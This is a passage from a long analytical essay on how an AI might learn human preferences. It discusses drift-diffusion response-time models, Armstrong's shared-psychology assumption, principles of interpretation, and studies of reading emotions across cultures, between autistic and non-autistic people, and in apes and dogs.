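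Sarma and Hay illustrate the danger with a household robot that cooks the family's pet because it has worked out that the animal is nutritious. A robot that expected people to form attachments would need much less evidence to avoid this. More generally, a learner with a better prior needs fewer examples and should do less harm if it acts while still learning.

Sarma and Hay also hope that shared values lie behind many conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may care about spices and the second about noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This is de Font-Reaulx's idea applied to two people. Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values are the whole of human values, and they acknowledge leaving out much detail.

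The list helps very little in the canteen example. Seeking covers both fruit and cake, and nothing in the list distinguishes temptation from a wish to look healthy. A later version, in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), is somewhat better suited to the problem because it adds a middle level of rewards that humans have elaborated, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. A concern for what colleagues think would fit there. But the prior would still need an estimate of how common such concerns are at lunch counters, which would have to come from psychologists who study people.

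A prior has the most influence where observation can't correct it. Suppose the assistant initially treats temptation as nine times as likely as a wish to look healthy. Because the two models predict the same orders, the assistant will still put the odds that the woman prefers fruit at about 9 to 1, however many days it observes her. If that ratio came from an unreliable study, the assistant can't detect the mistake from her ordinary orders.

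This makes it important that the research is reliable. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, call for an organised effort to replicate the main findings about human values before anyone builds AI systems on them, citing very low replication rates in several fields. The disagreement among the seventy teams about the same fMRI recordings is another reason for caution.

They would begin with "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work. One candidate concerns where emotions come from. Panksepp thought evolution had built seven emotional systems into the brains of all mammals. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people mostly construct emotions through social inference, and that the animal studies may rest on questionable interpretations. If she is right, an AI that learns human values by assuming Panksepp's seven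 systems would be using the wrong model.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that researchers choose which studies to repeat by nominating candidates openly and then debating them, perhaps in structured rounds of expert opinion. By 2018 they had set up an online project to collect nominations. Replication could confirm that a brain circuit is active when an animal looks for food, but it could not show that an AI should satisfy whatever urges that circuit produces in people.

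### What response times add

Response times are much easier to collect than brain recordings, and researchers interpret them with a model that both psychologists and neuroscientists use. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between fruit and cake gathers evidence for one or the other until she has enough to decide. The evidence fluctuates randomly, but it drifts on average towards the option she values more. If v is the difference in value and a is the amount of evidence she requires, then

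P(fruit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 2a. A cautious person has a high a, so she chooses more consistently but takes longer.

As the first section explained, choices alone can't distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple relation that can:

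v / a = (share of fruit choices − share of cake choices) / average decision time.

Suppose two women each choose fruit 88% of the time, so the difference between the shares is 0.76. One has a = 1 and v = 1, and decides in 0.76 seconds on average. The other is twice as cautious and cares half as much, with a = 2 and v = 0.5, and takes about 3 seconds. Their choices look the same, but the learner can tell from their decision times whose preference is stronger. This assumes that the evidence fluctuates equally for both women, and that the learner can subtract the time they spend just looking at the plates.

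Response times help most when preferences are strong. For example, shoppers skip nearly every product an online shop recommends, so it is hard to tell from their choices which products they dislike most, but they tend to skip those fastest. In simulations built from three sets of human data, the paper's method identified the best option more reliably with response times than without them.

The strength of a preference also matters when a learner combines the preferences of many people. Suppose nine colleagues each prefer cake by 0.3 points and one prefers fruit by 4 points. Fruit is worth 0.13 points more on average. But with β = 2, about 58% of their choices will be for cake, because the tenth colleague can do no more than choose fruit every time, however strongly she prefers it.

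Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can correct this distortion even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. They tested the method on 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked either a smaller sum of money today or a larger sum a day to a year later. They wanted to estimate how the group, on average, weighed money against waiting. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the target trade-off, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone.

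The improvement is consistent but small, because choices alone came close to the target. Echenique and colleagues also calculated the target from choices, by estimating each participant's preferences separately and averaging them. The experiment therefore shows that response times can partly replace knowing who made which choice, but not that they reveal something a full record of each person's choices would miss. This is still an advantage for privacy, since the method needs no names, and a computer can easily record the times.

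The method assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence, but some people are slow, and some questions take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. With 61% to 83% of the data, it matched the accuracy of a method that uses only choices, although the response times in that experiment were simulated. *ResponseRank* needs a record of which answers came from the same person, at least while it sorts them. Designers therefore have to either track people or assume that they are all equally cautious.

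Response times may also help a learner predict the choices of new people. In a series of consumer experiments, *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* found that a drift-diffusion model predicted choices better than a standard choice-only model, and that its relative advantage was greater for new people than for further choices by the same people.

The response times of the woman in the canteen would show how close each decision was, but not why she made it. The temptation model and the model with a wish to look healthy predict the same orders and the same response times, because both give each option the same total pull.

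A more detailed theory of temptation could separate them. In the basic model, if the strength of the pull stays constant, her fast and slow decisions are equally likely to end in cake. But if the sight of cake attracts her at once and she thinks about her health a second later, she should choose fruit more often on the evenings when she hesitates. That pattern would be evidence of a conflict, but it wouldn't show which side an assistant should take.

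### Whether a capable learner needs either

Perhaps designers need neither brain data nor psychological theory in advance. If values affect what people do and write, then books, videos, purchases and conversations should contain evidence of them. A powerful enough learner might work out the structure of human values from this evidence on its own, including parts that psychologists have missed.

Experiments on choice give this some support. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a neural network trained on people's answers to about 13,000 risky choice problems. It found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, and it reproduced prospect theory's S-shaped curve for gains and losses without being instructed to. Another network, trained on 82.8 million moves in the board game four-in-a-row, exposed systematic failures in a psychological model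 of how people play it. Psychologists can use such a network as a benchmark, since their theory needs work wherever the network predicts much better.

One reply is that theory reduces the amount of data a network needs. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) discusses what is probably the same experiment on risky choices. It notes that the network beat every psychological theory when trained on the whole data set, but predicts that theory will improve such networks. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes a way to do this. The researchers first trained a network on artificial choices generated by a psychological model, then adjusted it with real ones. It reached similar accuracy with significantly less human data. An assistant will see only a few hundred of one woman's meals, so needing less data matters even if data about people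 in general are plentiful.

The other reply, which also applied to Centaur, is that predicting choices doesn't identify preferences. A program can surpass every human expert at Go because the rules determine who has won, but no such rule determines whether a learner has identified what someone wants.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against writing psychological theories into an AI by hand, because a capable learner may well find better descriptions of human behaviour than researchers can. The designers would still need a way to check which parts of those descriptions the AI treats as preferences.

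### What to measure in the canteen

The assistant could begin with the evidence that is easiest to collect. It could time how long the woman takes to order, which would show whether she prefers the cake strongly or only slightly. It could ask why she orders fruit, and use her reasons to predict what she would think of a dish she has never seen. It could also offer her the order form that her colleagues can't see, to test whether she orders fruit because of how it looks to them.

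If she still orders fruit in private, researchers can't tell from her orders whether the reason is temptation or a wish to think of herself as someone who eats fruit, so a recording could now be worth making. Measuring her pleasure while she eats each dish would also test whether the cake attracts her more than she enjoys it. Without the competing explanations, the researchers would not know which signal to record or what it would mean.

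## How people read one another's preferences

Even without a scanner or a written theory, a friend who sat with the woman in the canteen for three days would probably conclude that the woman wants to eat fruit but can't resist cake. The woman might well agree. Since the woman's behaviour fits any preference, the friend must be adding something of her own to what she sees.

### An argument from shared machinery

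Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* (2019) tries to identify what people add when they interpret one another. It starts with statements that almost everyone accepts. If someone turns red, shouts at a man and punches him, she is probably angry with him. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone who tells a close friend an intimate secret probably trusts that friend. People agree on these statements without looking inside anyone's head, and the person described usually agrees too.

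Armstrong's explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution takes short cuts, so people assess one another with the same kind of mental machinery.
2. Each person also uses this machinery to assess herself.
3. A person's view of herself therefore largely agrees with other people's views of her, and those views largely agree with each other.
4. So one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what those preferences and that rationality really are.

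Researchers can find out how far people agree by asking them, but agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. If fifty colleagues and the woman herself all say that she prefers fruit, their statements are only more behaviour and do not by themselves establish what she prefers. Armstrong therefore presents the last step as a normative assumption. This shared-psychology assumption is that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative.

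Assuming that human judgements are informative lets a learner rule out absurd explanations, since no colleague would suggest that the woman wants nothing, or that she wants cake and deliberately orders the opposite on forms. But "informative" means only that a friend is more likely to say "she gave in to temptation" when the woman did than when she didn't. The assumption doesn't specify how much more likely.

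Armstrong thinks researchers already rely on it without noticing. When they build a formal model of a person, they pick scenarios and adjust the model until the agent looks human. For example, they may assume near-perfect rationality when an agent has few options but not when it has many. He sees nothing wrong with this, provided they admit they are projecting their own sense of human rationality onto the agent. The doughnut shop on the street map is an example of this projection. Readers accept Alice's detour as a lapse because they have made similar detours themselves.

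Researchers disagree about whether evolution had to build special machinery for this. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* questions the usual belief that empathy is so complex that it needs a separate module. If the brain learns what is good for its owner, some of that learning may carry over to other people. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that adults distinguish their own experiences from other people's. Liking tofu doesn't make someone like feta, and likewise, without some evolved mechanism, her feelings about eating tofu shouldn't affect how she feels about someone else eating it. Armstrong's argument could hold either way, because people who learned to read one another in similar ways might also end up with similar machinery.

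### Imagining being her, or knowing what people are like

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how this mechanism works. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed the simulation account, in which the friend uses her own mind as a model of the woman's. She imagines that it is six in the evening, that she is hungry and that she has ordered fruit. Then she lets her own decision process run without acting on it, notices that the cake tempts her, and attributes that temptation to the woman.

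On the theory account, the friend applies generalisations that she has learned or inherited, much as she would to predict the weather. She knows that people often order healthier food than they eat, and that they behave better when colleagues are watching. She can apply these generalisations even if cake has never tempted her.

People can simulate another person's mind well only if it is like their own, but they can use a theory to describe a mind quite unlike theirs. The shared-psychology assumption is therefore most natural if people understand one another mainly by simulation.

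Some evidence suggests that people use their own physical state to predict how others feel. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and so were thirsty, were more likely to expect thirst to trouble the hikers more than hunger.

Other evidence points to theory. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but, when asked, denied that its position had influenced them. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used cases of this kind against simulation. Most people who hear about the result are surprised, but someone who predicted the shoppers' choices by running her own decision process should reproduce the bias without having to know about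 it. Simulationists can answer that reading about a table of stockings gives that process different input from standing in front of one. Many researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation.

A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, another of Armstrong's essays, makes a good case that people could learn the concept of wanting the way they learn any other concept. A new factory worker hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping". After a few days he works out that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and often has a loose belt, although some cases stay unclear. He could learn "wants to take a walk" from examples in the same way, and eventually "wants" in general. The commenter also points out that a prison guard can see that a prisoner is trying to escape without feeling any empathy for him.

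Armstrong replies that a doorknob exists in the world but a goal is an interpretation that people put on an agent. The commenter accepts the formal result and claims only that labelled examples can teach an everyday concept. That seems right, but the labels come from people who already read one another in the same way. The method is also weakest in unclear cases. If a woman orders fruit and eats cake, ten clear examples of wanting something would teach a learner little about what she wants.

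### Rules for interpreting a stranger

Philosophers met much the same problem in the study of language. What a stranger says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and an interpreter who knows neither has to infer both from her speech. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson proposed using the principle of charity, which is to assume that the stranger is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Holding her beliefs fixed in this way lets the interpreter work out what her words mean.

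In Davidson's best-known example, a ketch sails past and someone says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where one of the masts stands. If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, his listener will probably conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged the mast's position.

Richard Grandy argued in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that interpreters who follow the principle of charity sometimes credit people with truths they had no way of knowing. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in sight with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. But a philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight, is drinking the only martini at the party. Under the principle of charity, Paul is talking about the man in the garden, because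 that makes his remark true. A far more natural interpretation is that he made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter therefore looks for a pattern of beliefs, desires and circumstances as much like her own as possible, including the mistakes she would have made.

The two principles lead to different interpretations in the canteen. Under charity, if it extends from beliefs to choices, the interpreter prefers the explanation with the fewest errors, which is that the woman wants fruit in the morning and cake in the evening. Under humanity, the interpreter can allow for a lapse, because she has had lapses herself. The principle of humanity is close to the shared-psychology assumption, but Grandy offers it as a rule for interpreting people, and Armstrong adds an evolutionary explanation of why following it tends to produce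 agreement.

David Lewis posed a harder version of the problem in his own *Radical Interpretation* (1974). His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Two of Lewis's constraints matter most here: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be the ones the interpreter would have had in his place. Lewis anticipated the objection that this standard is only the interpreter's opinion, and asked whose opinion she should use instead.

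Lewis also held that if two quite different accounts of Karl ever satisfied every known constraint perfectly, that would show a constraint was missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem can be read as showing how many accounts remain possible without the constraints.

The main disagreement is about where the constraints come from. Davidson thought charity was a condition of interpreting anyone at all, because we would have no reason to say a creature had beliefs if most of them came out false. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong treats the human way of reading minds as an accident of evolution. His evidence is that people so readily see motives in the wind, the stars and the stock market. Weakening this tendency would reduce these errors, but people would then misread each other more often. He expects that if humans met an alien species, each would misjudge what the other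 wanted, however much information they had.

Researchers can't study how people read alien minds, but they have studied how people read minds that differ less from their own. If people can read one another because their minds are similar, they should do worse as the difference grows.

### Faces and voices from other cultures

Most of this research concerns emotions rather than preferences. The two are related, since someone who cannot tell delight from disgust will struggle to guess what another person wants.

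*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that people everywhere recognised emotions better than chance, but did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page on the How Emotions Are Made website, puts the evidence at 87 articles and more than 22,000 participants. On average, people chose the expected label for just under 80% of posed faces from their own culture and 68% of those from other cultures. If they always chose from six emotions, guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so their advantage over guessing would be roughly four fifths as large for faces from other cultures as for faces from their own.

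The gap was smaller between groups that had more contact, which Elfenbein and Ambady measured by whether the groups lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Members of a majority were also worse at reading a minority than the minority was at reading them. Both patterns would be hard to explain if accuracy depended only on innate ability. A minority has more practice at reading the majority, and probably has more need to do it.

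Results for voices are similar. Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in speakers from other cultures more often than chance would predict, and again did better with speakers from their own.

These figures support the idea of a shared psychology, with two qualifications. Accuracy across cultures was lower in studies with a balanced design, in which each group judges both its own expressions and the other's, so studies without this design may have overstated how well people read foreigners. In the experiments with posed faces, the right answer is the emotion the person was supposed to show, so people could score well by agreeing on what an angry face looks like, even if they couldn't tell whether a colleague is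 angry.

### Autistic and non-autistic people

Autism offers a test within a single culture. Clinicians define it partly by difficulties in social communication, and many experiments have found that autistic people struggle to identify what non-autistic people think and feel. Non-autistic people also misread autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimate how self-centred they are. Damian Milton called this two-way failure the "double empathy problem". His idea predicts that autistic people should communicate well with one another.

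Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested this with a version of the game of telephone in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person retold it to the second, and so on down the chain.

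On average, people passed on 12.4 details in the non-autistic chains, 13.0 in the autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed ones. Participants in mixed chains also tended to report less rapport. Autistic people seemed to share information with each other as well as non-autistic people did, and more information was lost when the two groups were mixed.

The paper describes the mixed chains as losing information faster, but its regression implies the opposite. According to the coefficients, the first person passed on about 20 details in a non-autistic chain and about 14.5 in a mixed one. After that, the non-autistic chains lost about 2.2 details per person and the mixed chains about 1.6. So most of the gap was already there in the first person's retelling. Only three people began mixed chains, and all three were non-autistic and knew that their listener was autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest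 that they may have been anxious or simplified the story on purpose. When the researchers measured everyone against the first person in the same chain, the mixed chains still did worse, but by less.

A much larger study did not find the effect. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 adults in chains of six in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, after a journal had accepted their plan. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. Mixed chains did as well as all-autistic and all-non-autistic ones. The fictional results were about eight times as probable under a model that left out the type of chain as under one that included it, and the factual results were 125 times as probable. Rapport did differ somewhat. People telling the story rated it about 35 points higher, on a 500-point scale,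 in non-autistic chains than in autistic or mixed ones.

Crompton and colleagues think the most likely reason for the disagreement is that the new participants varied more in age, ethnicity and IQ, which may have hidden the effect of matching people by diagnosis. The new participants were also younger, and younger autistic people may work harder to hide their autism. It seems more plausible that the earlier result was due in large part to its small sample. Both studies found that autistic people communicate well with one another, which is evidence against the idea that they simply lack the ability.

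Neither study shows much about reading preferences, since repeating a story about a bear doesn't require guessing what the storyteller wants. Crompton and colleagues cite more relevant experiments on predicting movements, in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted the actions of people in their own group more accurately. This is what the shared-psychology assumption implies, and it suggests that "human" may be too broad a category for that assumption. A non-autistic friend's view of what an autistic person wants should probably count for less than another autistic person's view.

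### Apes and dogs

People can read some other species surprisingly well. Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, showed 5,656 people short videos of chimpanzees and bonobos making ten common gestures. Viewers chose the meaning of each gesture from four options, such as "groom me" and "climb on my back". They were right 52.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With a line of text about the situation, they were right 57.3% of the time, but the researchers could not be confident that the difference was real. The only gesture viewers could not interpret was shaking an object.

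The participants were volunteers who had finished an online game, and about two thirds of those who started it are missing from the results, so the average person might do worse. The score is still impressive for people with no experience of apes. The study is also more relevant to reading preferences than the research on faces is, because most of the gestures are requests.

Researchers have inferred what an ape wants from which response makes it stop gesturing. If a chimpanzee scratches itself loudly until another grooms it, they infer that it was asking for grooming. This is sensible, but it assumes that the animal stops because it is satisfied, not because it has given up or settled for something else.

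Graham and Hobaiter leave open why people understand the gestures. Humans may have inherited the same repertoire, or they may work out the meanings because they have similar bodies and social goals and because many gestures look like the start of the requested action. *The origin of great ape gestural forms* supports the explanation based on resemblance but suggests that resemblance is probably not enough, since studies have found low comprehension of new gestures made by humans. The gesture also has to fit what the two animals are likely to be doing together.

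Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, asked 89 adults and 77 children to judge emotions in photographs of dog, chimpanzee and human faces. Both age groups found all five emotions harder to recognise in chimpanzees than in humans, but they recognised anger just as well in dogs as in humans. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than dogs are, so kinship can't explain why the dogs were easier to read.

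Experience explains part of how well people read dogs. Adults who had grown up in Europe, where many families treat dogs as members, read dogs' faces better than adults who had grown up in Muslim-majority countries, where people rarely keep dogs indoors. Owning a dog made no clear difference. The Europeans also did better with the human faces, all of which were white, but not with the chimpanzees, so they weren't better at the task in general. Among children, background didn't matter. The adults had apparently picked up a theory of dogs from the people around them.

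That theory may be less about dogs than it seems. Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes two experiments by Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne. They filmed a dog in pleasant situations, such as being offered a treat, and unpleasant ones, such as the arrival of a vacuum cleaner, then edited the videos to swap the situations. Viewers said the dog was agitated when it seemed to be reacting to the vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when the same movements seemed to be a reaction to its lead.

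The viewers may have imagined how they would feel in the dog's place, or they may have applied a rule such as "dogs love walks". A later experiment slightly supports the second explanation. In *Paw-spective shift*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) used pictures to put about 290 students in a good, neutral or bad mood before they watched videos of dogs. If the students had judged the dogs by their own feelings, those in a good mood should have rated the dogs as happier, but mood made no difference. In a second experiment the pictures showed dogs, and people who had seen the cheerful pictures rated the dogs in the videos as sadder, perhaps by comparison.

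Relying on the situation is reasonable, because treats usually do please dogs and a vacuum cleaner disappears from the scene only if someone edits it out of the video. Molinaro and Wynne also used the situation to decide which recordings showed a happy dog. If the subject were human, an observer could also ask how they felt.

### When everyone agrees and may be wrong

The most serious objection to Armstrong's argument is that when people agree about someone's preferences, their agreement could come from a shared habit and have little to do with that person. This happened when viewers of the dog videos agreed about the dog's feelings.

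Asking the person herself may not expose the error. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories that an outsider would use. In several of the experiments they discuss, participants' accounts of why they had acted closely matched the guesses of observers who had only read a description, and both were wrong. This is what we would expect on Armstrong's account, since people use the same machinery to interpret themselves and others. So the woman's agreement with her friend is weaker confirmation than it appears.

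Suppose the woman and three friends each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether she gave in to temptation or really wanted the cake, and that the two explanations are equally likely beforehand. If all four say "temptation" and their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of temptation are about 30 to 1. If they all rely on the same mental machinery and would always make the same mistake, their four opinions are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds are only about 2.3 to 1. The real odds are presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the number of people who agree.

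A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* raises the related worry that what people take to be their goals may only be signals. When one person is angry with another, both know what the anger means, but an outsider could interpret the same outburst as a friend's passing tantrum, a joke, theatre or a death threat. The woman in the canteen may say she wants fruit because it makes her look disciplined. She will say it more convincingly if she believes it, and her friends may believe it too. An assistant relying on the shared-psychology assumption would then take her public image for her preference.

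One reply is that people are quite good at looking past signals. When a woman orders fruit at work, a friend may believe she likes it, while a colleague may say she orders it only because the manager sees the forms. Both are using the same ability to infer preferences. Some signals fool everybody, but the assumption requires only that human judgements be better than nothing.

Armstrong could give a more radical reply. He holds that a preference is an interpretation, not a fact in the brain. If so, it is unclear what everyone would be mistaken about when the woman, her friends and her colleagues all agree after careful thought. Their agreement would be part of what makes the interpretation a good one. This reply works better for considered judgements than for first impressions. The viewers of the dog videos would surely have changed their minds if shown the original recordings, and the woman's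 friends might change theirs if they saw what she orders when she is alone.

A designer who uses human judgements can also reduce the risk of shared error by choosing observers who are likely to make different mistakes. If the assistant has already heard from one friend, three more friends who think exactly as the first does would leave the odds at 2.3 to 1. An outsider who is right only 60% of the time, but whose errors are independent, would raise them to 3.5 to 1 by agreeing. However, the people who understand the woman best are likely to share her blind spots, so choosing observers who don't share them may mean choosing people who understand her less well.

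## Whether a non-human interpreter can use models made for humans

Psychologists write for readers who already know what it is like to be hungry, embarrassed or angry, so they leave most of that knowledge out. A machine that reads their work may not be able to supply it.

Take a sentence of the kind found in introductory textbooks: "People become angry when someone treats them unfairly, and they want to get even." Suppose the canteen has one slice of cake left and the woman is next in the queue, but the manager gives the slice to a friend of his who has just walked in. A human reader can apply the sentence at once. A reader without human feelings would first need to know several things:

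- What counts as unfair: giving the slice to a friend does, but giving it to someone who had reserved it probably doesn't.
- What anger looks like: she may shout, but at work she is more likely to go quiet or become unusually polite.
- What getting even involves: she might make a sarcastic remark or a complaint, but she won't burn down the canteen.
- How long it lasts: she will probably forget a slice of cake by the next day, but not a lost promotion.
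- What kind of wanting this is: she may want the manager humiliated and still be horrified if somebody arranged it.

The last item matters most for value learning, because an assistant that took "want" literally would help her take revenge. A designer could add all five points to the model, but the additions use words such as "sarcastic" and "horrified", which also need explaining.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. His example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Sensible readers ask whether the quotation is genuine and what wars Herodotus knew, and they use their theory of mind to judge what he meant rather than taking the remark as an exact ranking. An algorithm without a theory of mind might treat a psychology paper as one more piece of human behaviour.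 It could predict the paper's words and still learn nothing from them about what a preference is.

### Projection, theory and imitation

A machine could interpret people by projecting its own mind onto them, as in the simulation account, but this depends on shared psychology. A machine that never gets hungry would have nothing like the woman's craving for the cake, so it would expect her to stick with fruit. When she took the cake, it might conclude that she had changed her mind. People make the opposite mistake when they attribute thunder to an angry god. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong notes that "Thor is angry" is a much more complex explanation than electromagnetism. It seems simple to people because they already have the mental machinery for anger.

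Language models may be a partial exception, because they learn from human writing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that they may develop internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology.

A machine could also apply an explicit theory of human minds without sharing human psychology. A formula for hyperbolic discounting gives the same answer whoever does the calculation. But a theory fails when it is too simple or doesn't cover the case. Economists often model people as rational agents with fixed preferences. This can work well for large groups, but it implies that the woman simply wants cake in the evening. Richer theories need words like "unfair", which a machine may misunderstand.

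The remaining option is to reproduce human judgements. Designers would collect many cases in which people said "she gave in to temptation" or "she was only being polite", and train a model to predict what people would say about new ones. The machine can do this without a human psychology, but the people who supply the judgements need one, so the method still relies on the shared-psychology assumption. The machine would also copy people's mistakes, such as misreading a dog because of what they think is happening around it. Designers could try to filter out errors and lies with a labelled database of them, but *Normative assumptions* objects that this is "just asking humans again". The method is also unreliable in cases unlike any that people have judged.

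### Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Armstrong argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want, and that designers will have to build it in deliberately. People use theirs without effort and can't say how it works. A human theory of mind should be very difficult to build because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless are often the hardest to program. Armstrong accepts that an AI could predict people without one, but he wants it to have one so that it separates preferences from mistakes the way people do.

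He doesn't expect anyone to write all of this out by hand. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes extracting the assumptions that people already make about one another. Its example is Alice, the poker player who may want Bob's money or may want Bob himself. In practice, an observer could find out which by watching how she responds when he flirts, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But the observer would be assuming that Alice behaves like a human. His theorem allows for a non-human Alice who wants Bob but acts, in every possible situation, exactly like someone who wants his money. People dismiss this possibility only because no human is like that. Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

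A commenter objected that people's methods of inferring preferences are just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that the methods are no easier to extract. But a machine that had learned them could interpret anyone, whereas learning one person's preferences tells it little about another's.

The commenter also pointed out a difficulty with looking for these methods in the brain. When a friend imagines how much the woman wants cake, the friend's brain contains a model of someone who wants cake. A machine examining that brain would have to attribute the craving to the woman, not the friend. Armstrong hopes that neuroscience will help identify such models, but the commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods are not good enough and won't be within ten years.

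The difficulty of the extraction depends on which of two scenarios is true. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled judgements are enough. Designers might label a certain case as an example of bias, and specify that people are at least weakly rational and often overlook actions they have never seen anyone take. The algorithm uses these judgements to form categories close to the human ones. It can then learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, because it can roughly interpret what their writers mean by a preference and can recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

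In the pessimistic scenario, even many labels are not enough because the categories are too tangled. Armstrong's example is anchoring, the bias in the experiment with social security numbers, which is formally very close to a taste. A person who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number resembles one who pays more for ice cream on a hot day. Hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how things would turn out, resembles neither. Some biases are therefore more like preferences than like other biases. The brain also uses the same parts for different purposes. For example, moral concern about purity draws on disgust.

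An algorithm in this situation would do well on the labelled cases, but in cases unlike them, what it called "preferences" would be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. Suppose designers had labelled thousands of choices between fruit and cake. The assistant might then notice that the woman always buys an expensive and rather bad tea because her grandmother drank it, and classify this as a bias to correct. The designers could add a label for the tea, but it would help only with similar cases. Armstrong thinks greater intelligence wouldn't solve the problem, because even an ideal learner misclassifies images if its labels are wrong or don't settle the difficult cases.

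A commenter on the same essay suggests that comparing what people do with what they approve of could reduce the number of labels needed. The same preferences should underlie both, so some of the differences must come from bias. The woman approves of fruit but eats cake, which suggests that something is distorting either her approval or her behavior. The comparison doesn't show which is distorted, but it could help the designers find where they most need a label.

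### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Machines learned to recognise cats without anyone specifying how, and they may learn theory of mind in the same way. The earlier objection about dividing a program into reusable parts is similar.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a non-human interpreter can use models made for humans. It holds that very different minds that learn to predict the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher most associated with the hypothesis, illustrates it with trees in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees without identifying any of them. But neural networks that learn only to predict their data often have a simple internal signal for "tree", such as the activity of one neuron.

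Wentworth argues that most details about a tree, such as the exact position of each molecule, have no predictable effect on anything far away, because random noise drowns it out. The concept "tree" summarises the remaining information, including what can be inferred from one tree about others. Such a summary is useful to any system that lacks the room to track every molecule. He expects humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. In 2020 he therefore gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

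The hypothesis could mean that other minds would form a concept on their own, or only that they would form it if they dealt with the thing it describes. Most civilisations would probably come up with the concept of a sphere on their own. Few aliens would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any who dealt with humans would soon need a shorthand for it. Human values are probably more like the body than the sphere. The weaker version of the hypothesis may be enough for value learning, since an assistant deals with humans.

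Wentworth has since narrowed his claim. He is now at least 85% confident that the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether "human values" is one. On this view, a capable machine in the canteen example would very likely have concepts for fruit, cake and health, but it might not divide the woman's behaviour into what she wants and what she can't resist.

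A commenter on *preferences as an instinctive stance* defends the stronger claim by comparing preferences to temperature. A scale that gave hotter things lower numbers would be about as simple as the usual one, but some things would still be hotter than others. Likewise, being able to model a preference mathematically in many ways doesn't show that there is no fact about what someone likes. Armstrong replies that an outside observer would still have no reason to settle on any particular set of preferences. The commenter seems right that the woman's enjoyment of cake is a fact about her, but that fact doesn't determine whether an assistant should serve her enjoyment or her resolution.

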